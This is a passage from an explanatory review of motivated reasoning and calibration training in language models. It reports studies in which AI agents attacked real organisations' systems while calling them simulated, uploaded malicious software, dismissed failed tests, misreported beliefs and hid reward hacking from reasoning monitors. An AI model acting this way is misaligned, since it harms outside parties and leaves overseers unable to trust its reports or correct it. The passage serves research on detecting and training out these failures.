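Some refusals were sensible. If every overlooked problem caused a failure, finding one would save 150 points, so a report with a 10% chance of revealing a problem would be worth 15 points, and spending 60 points on it would be a mistake. A report with a 70% chance would be worth 105 points. The models wrote about costs and benefits but hardly took this difference into account. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that often declined.

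Tafveez tested whether models avoid knowledge because it would oblige them to act. Across 50 scenarios, the study separately varied whether a model that found a problem had to deal with it before launch and whether the instructions said that this might delay or cancel the project.

| What the instructions said | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free, with no duty to act | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
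| Looking is free, with a duty to act and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Looking costs 60 points, with no duty to act | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

If a model preferred not to know, the duty should make it look less often even when looking is free. The duty did not deter GPT-5.5 or Opus at all. When looking meant losing 60 points, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation made both models look more often, from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. Tafveez suggests that the language of duty made inspection seem like a routine step. For these two models, the results favour saving points over strategic avoidance as the explanation.

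The case of o3 is less settled. When it had a duty to act and access was free, it inspected 86% of the time if the instructions did not mention cancellation and 40% of the time if they did. The duty alone had a modest effect, while the threat to the 100 points had a large one. Tafveez takes this as evidence that o3 was protecting its payoff rather than avoiding responsibility. But refusing free information because it might force one to give up a profitable plan is still strategic. In the experiment with hidden payments to another person, by contrast, the participants who chose not to look were protecting their comfort and could have kept the money anyway.

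Other results for o3 are mixed. When Tafveez removed the duty from the instructions in 25 cases where o3 had refused to look, o3 chose to look in 64% of them. The same edit changed none of GPT-5.5's 23 refusals. But the edit may also have removed the threat of cancellation, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. In the main experiment, o3 looked more often when the instructions warned that asking for the report would trigger a review that might cancel the project. If o3 were consistently protecting the payoff, it should have looked less often.

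No model explained a refusal by saying that it would rather not know. The model that classified the explanations checked for wilful ignorance first, so it would not have put such a case under another label, but its definition was strict. The explanations were also unreliable. When Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70% in cases where Sonnet had declined, Sonnet mentioned the change at least 92% of the time but changed its decision only 30% of the time. The pattern of choices is therefore better evidence than the models' explanations. Each choice was a single decision with the points spelled out, and a model might behave differently if it had to notice that a check was missing.

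### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

A model that looks for evidence may still look for the wrong kind. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers, and learned whether they fitted the rule. The researchers counted how many proposals fitted the model's current guess and how many did not.

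Every model proposed more sets of numbers that fitted its guess about the rule than sets that didn't. The imbalance was largest for Qwen3-32B, which proposed about seven sets that fitted for every one that didn't. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tried numbers that didn't fit their guesses generally found the rule more often.

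A preference for testing examples that fit the current guess is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a model guesses that the rule is "three even numbers". If the true rule is "even numbers in increasing order", the set 8, 2, 10 fits the guess but gets a "no", which shows that the guess is too broad. But if the guess is "numbers that go up by two" and the true rule is "any increasing numbers", every set that fits the guess gets a "yes", so testing such sets never reveals the error. Jhaveri and colleagues, who credit this point to the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, used mostly broad hidden rules, so fitting examples were usually the less useful choice.

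Written reasoning made the models more successful but no more likely to run tests that went against their guesses. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but the share of its tests that went against its guess fell. A capable model can apparently make up for choosing tests poorly by drawing better conclusions from the results.

The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a property of the previous example and propose an example with the opposite property. The second was to find two complementary rules at once, one for the numbers that fitted and one for those that didn't. Among the models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Results were mixed for the others. When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, asking it for two rules lowered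 its success rate from 33% to 10%.

Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on tests that the same models had proposed when told to think in opposites. The models then found more rules even without that instruction, and they also improved at a different game, in which they had to work out which objects switch on a machine. On AIME 2025, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems when told that its answers were wrong and allowed five more attempts, compared with 33% for the original model. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to be statistically reliable. Confidence training may have roughly the opposite effect, since models trained that way wrote fewer of the words that often introduce rechecking.

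The game gave the model no incentive to keep a wrong guess. A test that went against the guess carried no greater penalty than one that fitted it, and the model was never rewarded for being sure. Its failure to challenge the guess is therefore confirmation bias, not motivated reasoning. The model may have been imitating people, since they make the same mistake on the same task and instructions designed for them helped the model. Inattention is a less plausible explanation, because the model had just stated the guess it failed to challenge.

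### Ignoring a solution in plain sight

Inattention is a much better explanation for a result in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. In two sets of tasks, one of command-line work and the other of repairs to real software, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

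On the command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, the help text appeared in more than 90% of each model's attempts, but each model used the command in fewer than 7%. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 97.5% and 0.5%.

The researchers checked whether agents left such files alone because they suspected a trap or considered using them cheating. They had another model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. In most cases, the agent's reasoning did not mention the solution at all. When the researchers put the solution in the user's prompt or in the agent's first step of reasoning, the agents used it and succeeded much more often, so they could understand it.

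On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b also used the solution more often when it had a larger reasoning budget, in 37% of attempts with a high budget compared with 11% with a low one. An agent that was deliberately avoiding the file would have no obvious reason to use it more when it had more time to think. Agents used the solution less often when they were given a special tool for editing files, perhaps because they went straight to editing without looking around. With ten attempts at each AppWorld task, a model trained only on AppWorld used the solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for a model trained on a wider range of command-line work.

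The agents had nothing to gain by ignoring these files, which would have helped them complete their tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that training on successful examples teaches agents to look for the information they expect and ignore everything else. The researchers tried three kinds of further training to correct this, but none worked.

An agent that passes over a failed test might do so from inattention, without any motive. Inattention explains the behavior of the coding agents in *FeatureArc* less well, since they noticed their failed tests and gave reasons for dismissing them. A researcher who suspects avoidance could repeat the evidence in a direct question. If the agent then uses it properly, inattention is the simpler explanation.

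### Predicting where a belief will move

The martingale property offers a way to look for distortion without knowing the correct answers, because a consistent reasoner's starting belief should reveal nothing about how that belief will change on average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on language models. They collected many questions, measured the model's belief before and after reasoning, and fitted the line

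change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief.

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero for a consistent reasoner. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than those that start low. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains on average 5 percentage points more than one that starts at 30%. The published scores apply to each step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If the score stayed at 0.1 for five steps, a 10-point gap between two beliefs would grow to about 16 points.

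The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions about future events, contested opinions from an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. When models reasoned on their own, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference. The average was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 when the instructions told models to favour their first view.

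GPT-4o estimated these beliefs from the text, not from the models' output probabilities or choices. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of other models and of two people who each checked about 20 problems. Random errors in the estimated starting belief would lower the score, because an estimate that was too high by chance would tend to be followed by an apparent fall. But a systematic error could raise it. If a model opens cautiously and ends with a firm conclusion, GPT-4o may record a rise in confidence when only the tone has changed.

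Higher scores went with worse forecasts, which is one reason to think the scores reflect a real problem. Combinations of model and instructions that scored near zero forecast slightly better than always answering 50%, while those that scored about 0.04 did slightly worse. Some other difference between the combinations might explain both the scores and the forecasts. He, Shirado and colleagues found no such link for the scientific papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of correctness.

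The Martingale Score detects changes in belief that depend on the starting belief. Suppose a coding agent gains from believing that its programs work, and raises that belief by 10 points wherever it starts. This violates the martingale property, but it only raises β₀, so the score stays at zero. A reward for certainty about any answer would tend to push high beliefs up and low beliefs down, which the score would detect. A researcher looking for motivated reasoning towards a fixed conclusion would also have to examine the average change in belief.

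None of the models had an evident reason to prefer one answer on these questions, so the results fit confirmation bias better than motivated reasoning. Imitation of human writing is again a plausible explanation, especially for the opinions, since people who write about contested questions usually build a case for the view they started with. The study did not vary the models' training or systematically examine models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether reward makes the pattern stronger.

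### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Two of the models had good evidence that they were on the real internet but decided that they were in a simulation, which allowed them to continue.

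In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the model saw signs that its surroundings were real, it usually described them as part of an elaborate simulation. It once wrote that a check for automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

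Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output that the model had received, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and did not discuss the question in the rest.

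These numbers exaggerate the bias somewhat. The original model was busy with a task and had read that it had no internet access, while the copies were answering a direct question and had no reason to expect a simulation. If that instruction made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and a given output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, a consistent reasoner would still put the probability of a simulation at 96% after one such output, but at only 28% after four independent ones. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, so the instruction can't justify its confidence for long.

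A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, provides a fairer comparison because it had spent a long time investigating whether its surroundings were real. It counted 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece counted 66%. When questioned afterwards, the original model always admitted at least some bias. These results come close to showing that it discounted evidence for counting against its favoured answer, but the separate copy also lacked the original's background information.

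Further experiments suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief was not the reason it continued. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

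Momentum may explain some of this. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This difference could arise without a motive, since a recent instruction may have more influence than an older one.

The best evidence that pressure to finish mattered comes from the internal research model. Its target machine had shut down, so it could no longer complete the exercise as intended. When Anthropic added a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun that started shortly after the target disappeared, and in 40% of reruns that started when it was considering whether the internet was real. This shows that the model would stop when stopping was acceptable, but the experiment did not measure whether it judged the evidence more fairly.

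Claude Opus 4.7, the third model that Anthropic examined in depth, behaved differently. It recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It said it had permission to attack 75% of the time when asked, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had given it. It had hardly considered whether it had permission before then, and a clear notice forbidding access reduced its activity against the company from about 69% of runs to 23%. Its behaviour looks more like negligence than a distorted reading of evidence.

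What any of these models believed is hard to establish. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that they attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that they were private, and in 13% otherwise, so it may sometimes have misreported what it believed. Tools for interpreting the network's activations also gave signs that it sometimes represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

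The company also looked for a cause in the models' training and found milder cases of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined for five recent models. About a tenth of Mythos 5's cases involved explaining away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch, as the coding agent might do. These cases did not become more common as training went on, though they should have if reward had consistently favoured them. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may also have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure, which would be an honest but harmful error.

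A comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 suggests that training can change how much a model engages in motivated reasoning. Both versions started from the same point midway through training. One then received more tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not proceed, including some that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible. In simulated tests, its reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The released version was also penalized during training for asking unnecessary questions, so the added tasks may not be the only reason for the difference.

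## Changes to reward and training that weaken the incentive

The simplest remedy is to reward only correct answers and ignore the model's beliefs. This removes the direct incentive for certainty, but it doesn't produce a calibrated model. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with true answers. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A model that always writes the same correct response earns the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep any probability on alternatives. The model can then be just as confident on similar questions where its response is wrong.

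A developer who wants honest confidence therefore has to reward it somehow, without giving the model a reason to inflate it.

### Scoring confidence against the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence. With the squared error, a model that states confidence *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if its answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right costs 0.21 on average if the model reports 0.7, and 0.30 if it reports 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average cost is

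*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

An honest report makes the second term zero. If hidden tests decide whether the program works, a coding agent gains nothing by explaining away a failure in one of its own tests, because doing so raises *q* without changing *p*.

The problem comes from the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Suppose a model is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Canberra" and reports 70% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it answers "Paris" and reports zero confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and its penalty is zero. This is an extreme case of choosing something easy to be certain about. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training on calibration alone, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, could teach models to do this, particularly larger ones.

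Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a reward for being right. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

An honest model earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. The guess of Canberra now earns 0.49, and the deliberate error still earns 0. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and truthfully reporting that probability.

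The reward for correctness has to be large enough. If it were half as large, an honest answer would earn *p*² − *p*/2 on average. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.06 by answering honestly, and would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but Damani and colleagues show that it can fail when added to a reward for correctness. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is −0.30 at *p* = 0.2 and stays below zero until *p* reaches about 0.65. Below that point, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns more, because it scores zero. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range in which a less accurate answer earns more, but no finite reward removes it. The logarithmic score has this problem and squared error does not because the logarithmic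 penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, while squared error never exceeds 1.

A small experiment confirmed the problem. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with squared error predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, while the one trained with the logarithmic score quickly learned a strategy that got none right.

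### What the repaired reward does to evidence-seeking

Under RLCR, an honest model's expected reward is *p*², the same convex shape that makes a calibrated agent seek evidence. RLCR can also make an overconfident agent seek evidence. The agent that is 90% sure its programs work, when only 60% of them do, learned to skip a 70% accurate test when its reward was its own confidence. Under RLCR, with hidden tests deciding whether the program works, running the same test raises its average reward from 0.27 to 0.31. Most of the agent's loss came from stating 90% confidence in broken programs, and the test reduces that loss because broken programs fail it more often and a failure lowers the agent's confidence. The gain would be larger if the agent could also repair a program that fails.

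RLCR does not stop an agent from choosing easier work. An honest agent earns an average of 0.36 for a difficult program with a 60% chance of working and 0.98 for a trivial one with a 99% chance, so the developer has to set the task and decide what counts as completing it.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, which included both essential paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both essential paragraphs and on six sets of questions about other subjects. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

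| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also did slightly better than training a second model only to judge the first one's answers, an approach that needs more computing power in both training and use. In mathematics, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10, but the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

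RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this analysis explains only a little of the improvement. Asking the model trained on correctness for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

The RLCR model was still far from calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%. The experiment also did not test the prediction about seeking evidence, because the model could learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing but had no way to look for it. All of these results concern stated confidence, which may not match the beliefs a model acts on.

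### When accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues found that RLCR made Qwen3-8B better calibrated on AIME 2024 than training on correctness alone did, but noticeably less accurate. They attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its confident responses are right more often than its hesitant ones. An update that favours right responses then also favours confident ones, which makes the overconfidence worse. An update that reduces confidence shifts probability towards hesitant responses, which are more often wrong. They prove that under these assumptions the two updates always partly oppose each other.

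DCPO has the model write its answer first and then its confidence. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. This should also remove the motive for a deliberate error, because good calibration doesn't increase the reward for the answer tokens.

DCPO compares a model's stated confidence partly with the share of its attempts at the question that were correct, which is a steadier target than a single result. If a model is right half the time, a single result of 0 or 1 is 0.5 away from its true success rate, while the average of 16 attempts is typically about 0.125 away. Across five mathematics tests, DCPO was as accurate as training on correctness alone and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

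A developer can also reward the decision to answer instead of a stated confidence, so the model has no confidence number to inflate. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) let the user set a target *t*, the accuracy that answers should reach. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*). With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer earns −9. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average −1 by answering, so it should decline. With a 95% chance it would average 0.5, so it should answer.

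An earlier attempt to train a model with this reward failed because the model behaved almost identically whatever the target. He, He and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which divided the rewards for each question by their spread. If half of a model's attempts are right and half are wrong, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. This removed most of the penalty meant to teach the model caution. They left out the division, as Damani and colleagues had done, and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training.

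With those changes, Qwen3-4B-Base responded to the target accuracy. Over eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the model declined to answer from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% the user had asked for. The model judged its own reliability well enough to improve its choice of which questions to answer, but not well enough to reach the target.

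### Buying a few true answers

All of these methods require known correct answers, and the reason for rewarding confidence was to avoid the expense of obtaining them. A compromise is to keep the self-generated reward for most questions and pay for correct answers to some.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested what causes the collapse under majority voting. They trained three Qwen3 models on their own majority answers, and performance improved, then fell sharply. The majority answers had become less and less accurate before the fall. When the researchers left out questions with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable. Identifying those questions requires an answer key, so leaving them out isn't a practical fix, but the result suggests that work on a fix should focus on correcting wrong majority answers.

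A wrong majority vote does more harm when some of the model's attempts were right. Suppose a model attempts two questions eight times each, and on both questions five attempts agree on a wrong answer. The other three attempts are right on the first question and wrong on the second. Majority voting reinforces the five wrong attempts on both questions. Obtaining the true answer to the first question reverses the direction of training, because the three right attempts now earn the reward. Obtaining it for the second only cancels a bad update, since there is no right attempt to reinforce.

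The researchers measure this value as the distance between the training signals with and without the true answer. For these two questions, it is 5.7 and 2.8. In their comparison, obtaining true answers for the questions with the largest distance worked best. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random or by how the model's answers were distributed.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so the CARE method predicts the distance instead. One small classifier estimates which majority answers are reliable, and another estimates which of the rest are most worth correcting. CARE trains on the reliable majority answers, obtains true answers for the cases most worth correcting, and discards the others. With true answers for 20% of the questions, it beat plain majority voting on mathematics and logic problems and came much closer to the performance of training with true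 answers for every question.

CARE's stated aim is to produce the best model saved at any point during training, so a good score does not rule out a later decline. The classifiers also judge reliability from signs such as the model's internal activations and how often its answers agree, so an error the model makes consistently will look reliable. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer, the vote has no effect on training and does no further damage, but CARE is unlikely to obtain the correct answer.

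### Anchoring confidence to worked solutions

*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a self-certainty reward with a small number of verified solutions, for fields such as cybersecurity where expert labels are scarce. For each question with a verified solution, its method, HyTuning, sets how much training relies on the model's own certainty and how much on imitating the solution, based on how much the model's confidence in its final answer grows as it reasons. HyTuning measures this growth by averaging the increase in the logarithm of that confidence over the reasoning steps, counting any decrease as zero.

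If confidence in the final answer rises from 20% to 40% to 80%, the score is 0.69. If confidence is 80% before the reasoning starts and stays there, the score is zero because the reasoning has contributed nothing, and the method relies on the verified solution instead. This is a reasonable way to catch a model that settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it.

However, the formula cannot separate good arguments from persuasive rationalisations, which also raise confidence step by step. And because it leaves out decreases, confidence that rises from 20% to 80%, falls back to 20% and returns to 80% scores 0.92, more than the steady climb. Ma, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a high score proves little. Four experts rated the reasoning without knowing its scores. Poorly supported conclusions were concentrated among the low scores, but higher scores did not reliably mean better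 reasoning.

With few verified solutions, HyTuning averaged 54.1% accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and one general test. Intuitor, which uses self-certainty alone, averaged 49.4%, and training with a reward for correct answers averaged 49.2%. When all the training questions had verified solutions, HyTuning averaged 56.7% and training with the reward for correct answers averaged 57.0%, so HyTuning is useful mainly when verified solutions are scarce. It also leaves much of the original incentive in place, because the model still trains on self-certainty alone for the many questions without a verified solution.

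### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some problems need no answer key because anyone can check a proposed solution. Finding two factors of 9,991 takes some work, but you can quickly check 97 and 103 by multiplying them. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model to check its own solutions and found that it kept improving, without the collapse they had seen when they rewarded certainty or agreement. They call this evidence preliminary.

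The method sounds like the self-grading in Zhou's experiment, where the judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed at 20%. The two probably differ in the kind of check they use. A model's confidence and writing quality can affect a general verdict on an argument, but they don't change the result of a multiplication. Self-verification should therefore be safest where the check is mechanical, and become more like self-grading as the check requires more judgement.

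Ordinary text is another source of outside facts. He, Zuo and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of a real document. One of these, RLP, rewards a chain of thought for how much it helps the model predict the text that follows. This reward depends on the model's beliefs, but a person has already written the text, so the model cannot gain by becoming certain of different words. Another method, DuPO, has the model reconstruct its input from its output. This check is easier to defeat because an output could preserve the input without doing anything useful with it.

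For some questions, such as whether a law is fair or what the economy will look like in fifty years, nobody can check the answer, at least in time to train on it. Proper scoring rules need an outcome, and an expert's label would only be an opinion. A developer can train for calibration on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was 0.21, against 0.46 for training on correctness, which suggests that some of it does. But measuring that error required known answers, so the result doesn't show whether calibration carries over to questions without them.

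Consistency checks such as the Martingale Score don't require known answers, but they make poor rewards. A model that never updates its beliefs gets a perfect score of zero, so training on the score could teach the model to ignore evidence. For questions without known answers, it is probably safest not to reward confidence at all.

### Separating the judge from the model

A model that grades its own work can raise its reward by improving the work or by influencing the grade. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to find opportunities for the latter. An arrow in the diagram means that one thing influences another. If a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through some quantity to its reward, the agent may have a reason to manipulate that quantity.

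A coding agent rewarded for its confidence can raise its reward by becoming more confident, without improving the program. If hidden tests alone determine the reward, and the agent can't reach them, its actions can affect the reward only through the program. In one of Everitt and colleagues' solutions, an agent that could rewrite its reward function judges each plan by its current function, so installing a more generous one doesn't raise a plan's score.

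A diagram shows where an incentive might arise but not its direction. The diagrams for RLCR and for a bonus for certainty both have an arrow from stated confidence to reward. The bonus increases the reward for stating higher confidence, whereas under RLCR's formula, inflated confidence lowers the expected reward.

If the judge is a copy of the model and is updated along with it, training can also change the judge's standards. Freezing the judge prevents this, but its mistakes then stay fixed and the model can learn to exploit them. Intuitor's model did so by padding its responses to get higher scores from a frozen judge. A developer could instead keep retraining the judge on true labels for the model's latest answers, so that those labels, rather than the model's reward, determine how the judge changes. CARE does this with its classifiers, using labels it collects in each round. The judge's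 accuracy then depends on the quality of its recent labels.

A model can also be a biased judge of its own work without being rewarded for leniency. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The bias grew as the researchers fine-tuned models to better recognise their own writing. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this bias, though two models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

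OpenAI tried keeping one model but separating its rewards. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), a model gave its main answer and then reported whether it had done what the instructions required. OpenAI rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. A coding agent trained this way could admit that it had skipped the tests without losing any reward it had earned by skipping them. DCPO separates confidence from correctness for a similar reason.

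The model often confessed when its main answer had lied or left out a failing, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method exposes bad behaviour but doesn't discourage it, since the main answer keeps its reward. It also works better for misreporting than for self-deception, because an agent that has convinced itself that a failed test was irrelevant doesn't think it has anything to confess. Somebody still has to judge whether the confession is honest, and that judge can make mistakes.

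### Taking control of the evidence away from the agent

An agent can avoid evidence only if it decides whether to look, so a developer can make certain checks compulsory. Compulsory checks complement a penalty for deception, which by itself gives an agent more reason not to learn anything it would have to hide. Tafveez's models always read the safety report when reading it was free and did not oblige them to act, but Tafveez did not test a compulsory check.

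A compulsory check can backfire if the agent remains free to interpret the result. If the overconfident agent updates correctly, the 70% accurate test lowers its average confidence from 90% to 88.1%. Suppose instead that it accepts every pass but dismisses every failure as a glitch. Its confidence then rises to 95.5% after a pass and stays at 90% after a failure, for an average of 93%. If its reward is its own confidence, it receives more reward with the compulsory test than without it. A required check therefore needs a reward that depends on the outcome, or at least a rule for interpreting a failure.

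The developer should also set the number of tests in advance. Suppose a broken program has a 30% chance of passing a test. If the agent can repeat the test up to five times with independent results and report only a pass, the chance that the program appears to pass rises to 83%. Hidden tests and answer keys prevent this because somebody else chooses them before the agent starts work. Training on correctness already relies on them. But an agent can pass every test and still fail at something nobody thought to include.

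A second party could also look for the evidence, ideally one that benefits from finding a fault. Prompts to seek counterexamples helped some of Jhaveri and colleagues' models, but they leave the choice of tests with the model that made the guess. The reviewer that Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs is closer to an independent second party, and it was far more doubtful about a faulty patch than an ordinary reviewer was. But readers have to allow for how a hostile reviewer selects its evidence. If each of twenty tests has a 5% chance of failing a sound program, and the results are independent, the reviewer has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure to show.

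Damani and colleagues also controlled the evidence, by choosing which paragraphs the model saw, and the model learned to match its confidence to that evidence. But their reward already favoured honesty. Neither Tafveez nor Kaddour and colleagues trained a model. How far these rules would restrain a model trained to value its own certainty is still a matter of theory.

### Why penalising excuses can hide them

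Training can penalise a model when its chain of thought contains an excuse for ignoring a failed test. But the penalty applies to what the model writes, so the model can avoid it by writing something else and still ignore the test.

Google ran into this problem with a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. In one training run, the developers accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

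During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% is the increase in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in hacking-related terms suggests. In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the silence.

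The run did not reward confidence, but the same thing could happen with motivated reasoning. A coding agent that loses reward for writing "this failure is unrelated to my change" could learn to examine the failure properly. It could also learn to stop mentioning the failure, which takes less work and leaves it just as certain. A developer reading only the chain of thought might not be able to tell which it had learned. The penalty would also have removed some of the best evidence of the problem, since Howe and Carroll, like Anthropic, found motivated reasoning largely by reading what models wrote.

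Penalizing only the final answer may not fully prevent a model from learning to obfuscate its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments with Qwen3-4B, explains that innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so the penalty can reinforce both.

A developer can still penalise the behaviour itself. With the coding agent, this means lowering the reward when the program fails a hidden test that the agent said it would pass, whatever the agent explained or left out. Google could see that hacking had increased because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who trains on confidence would need a similar measure that does not depend on the model's own account.
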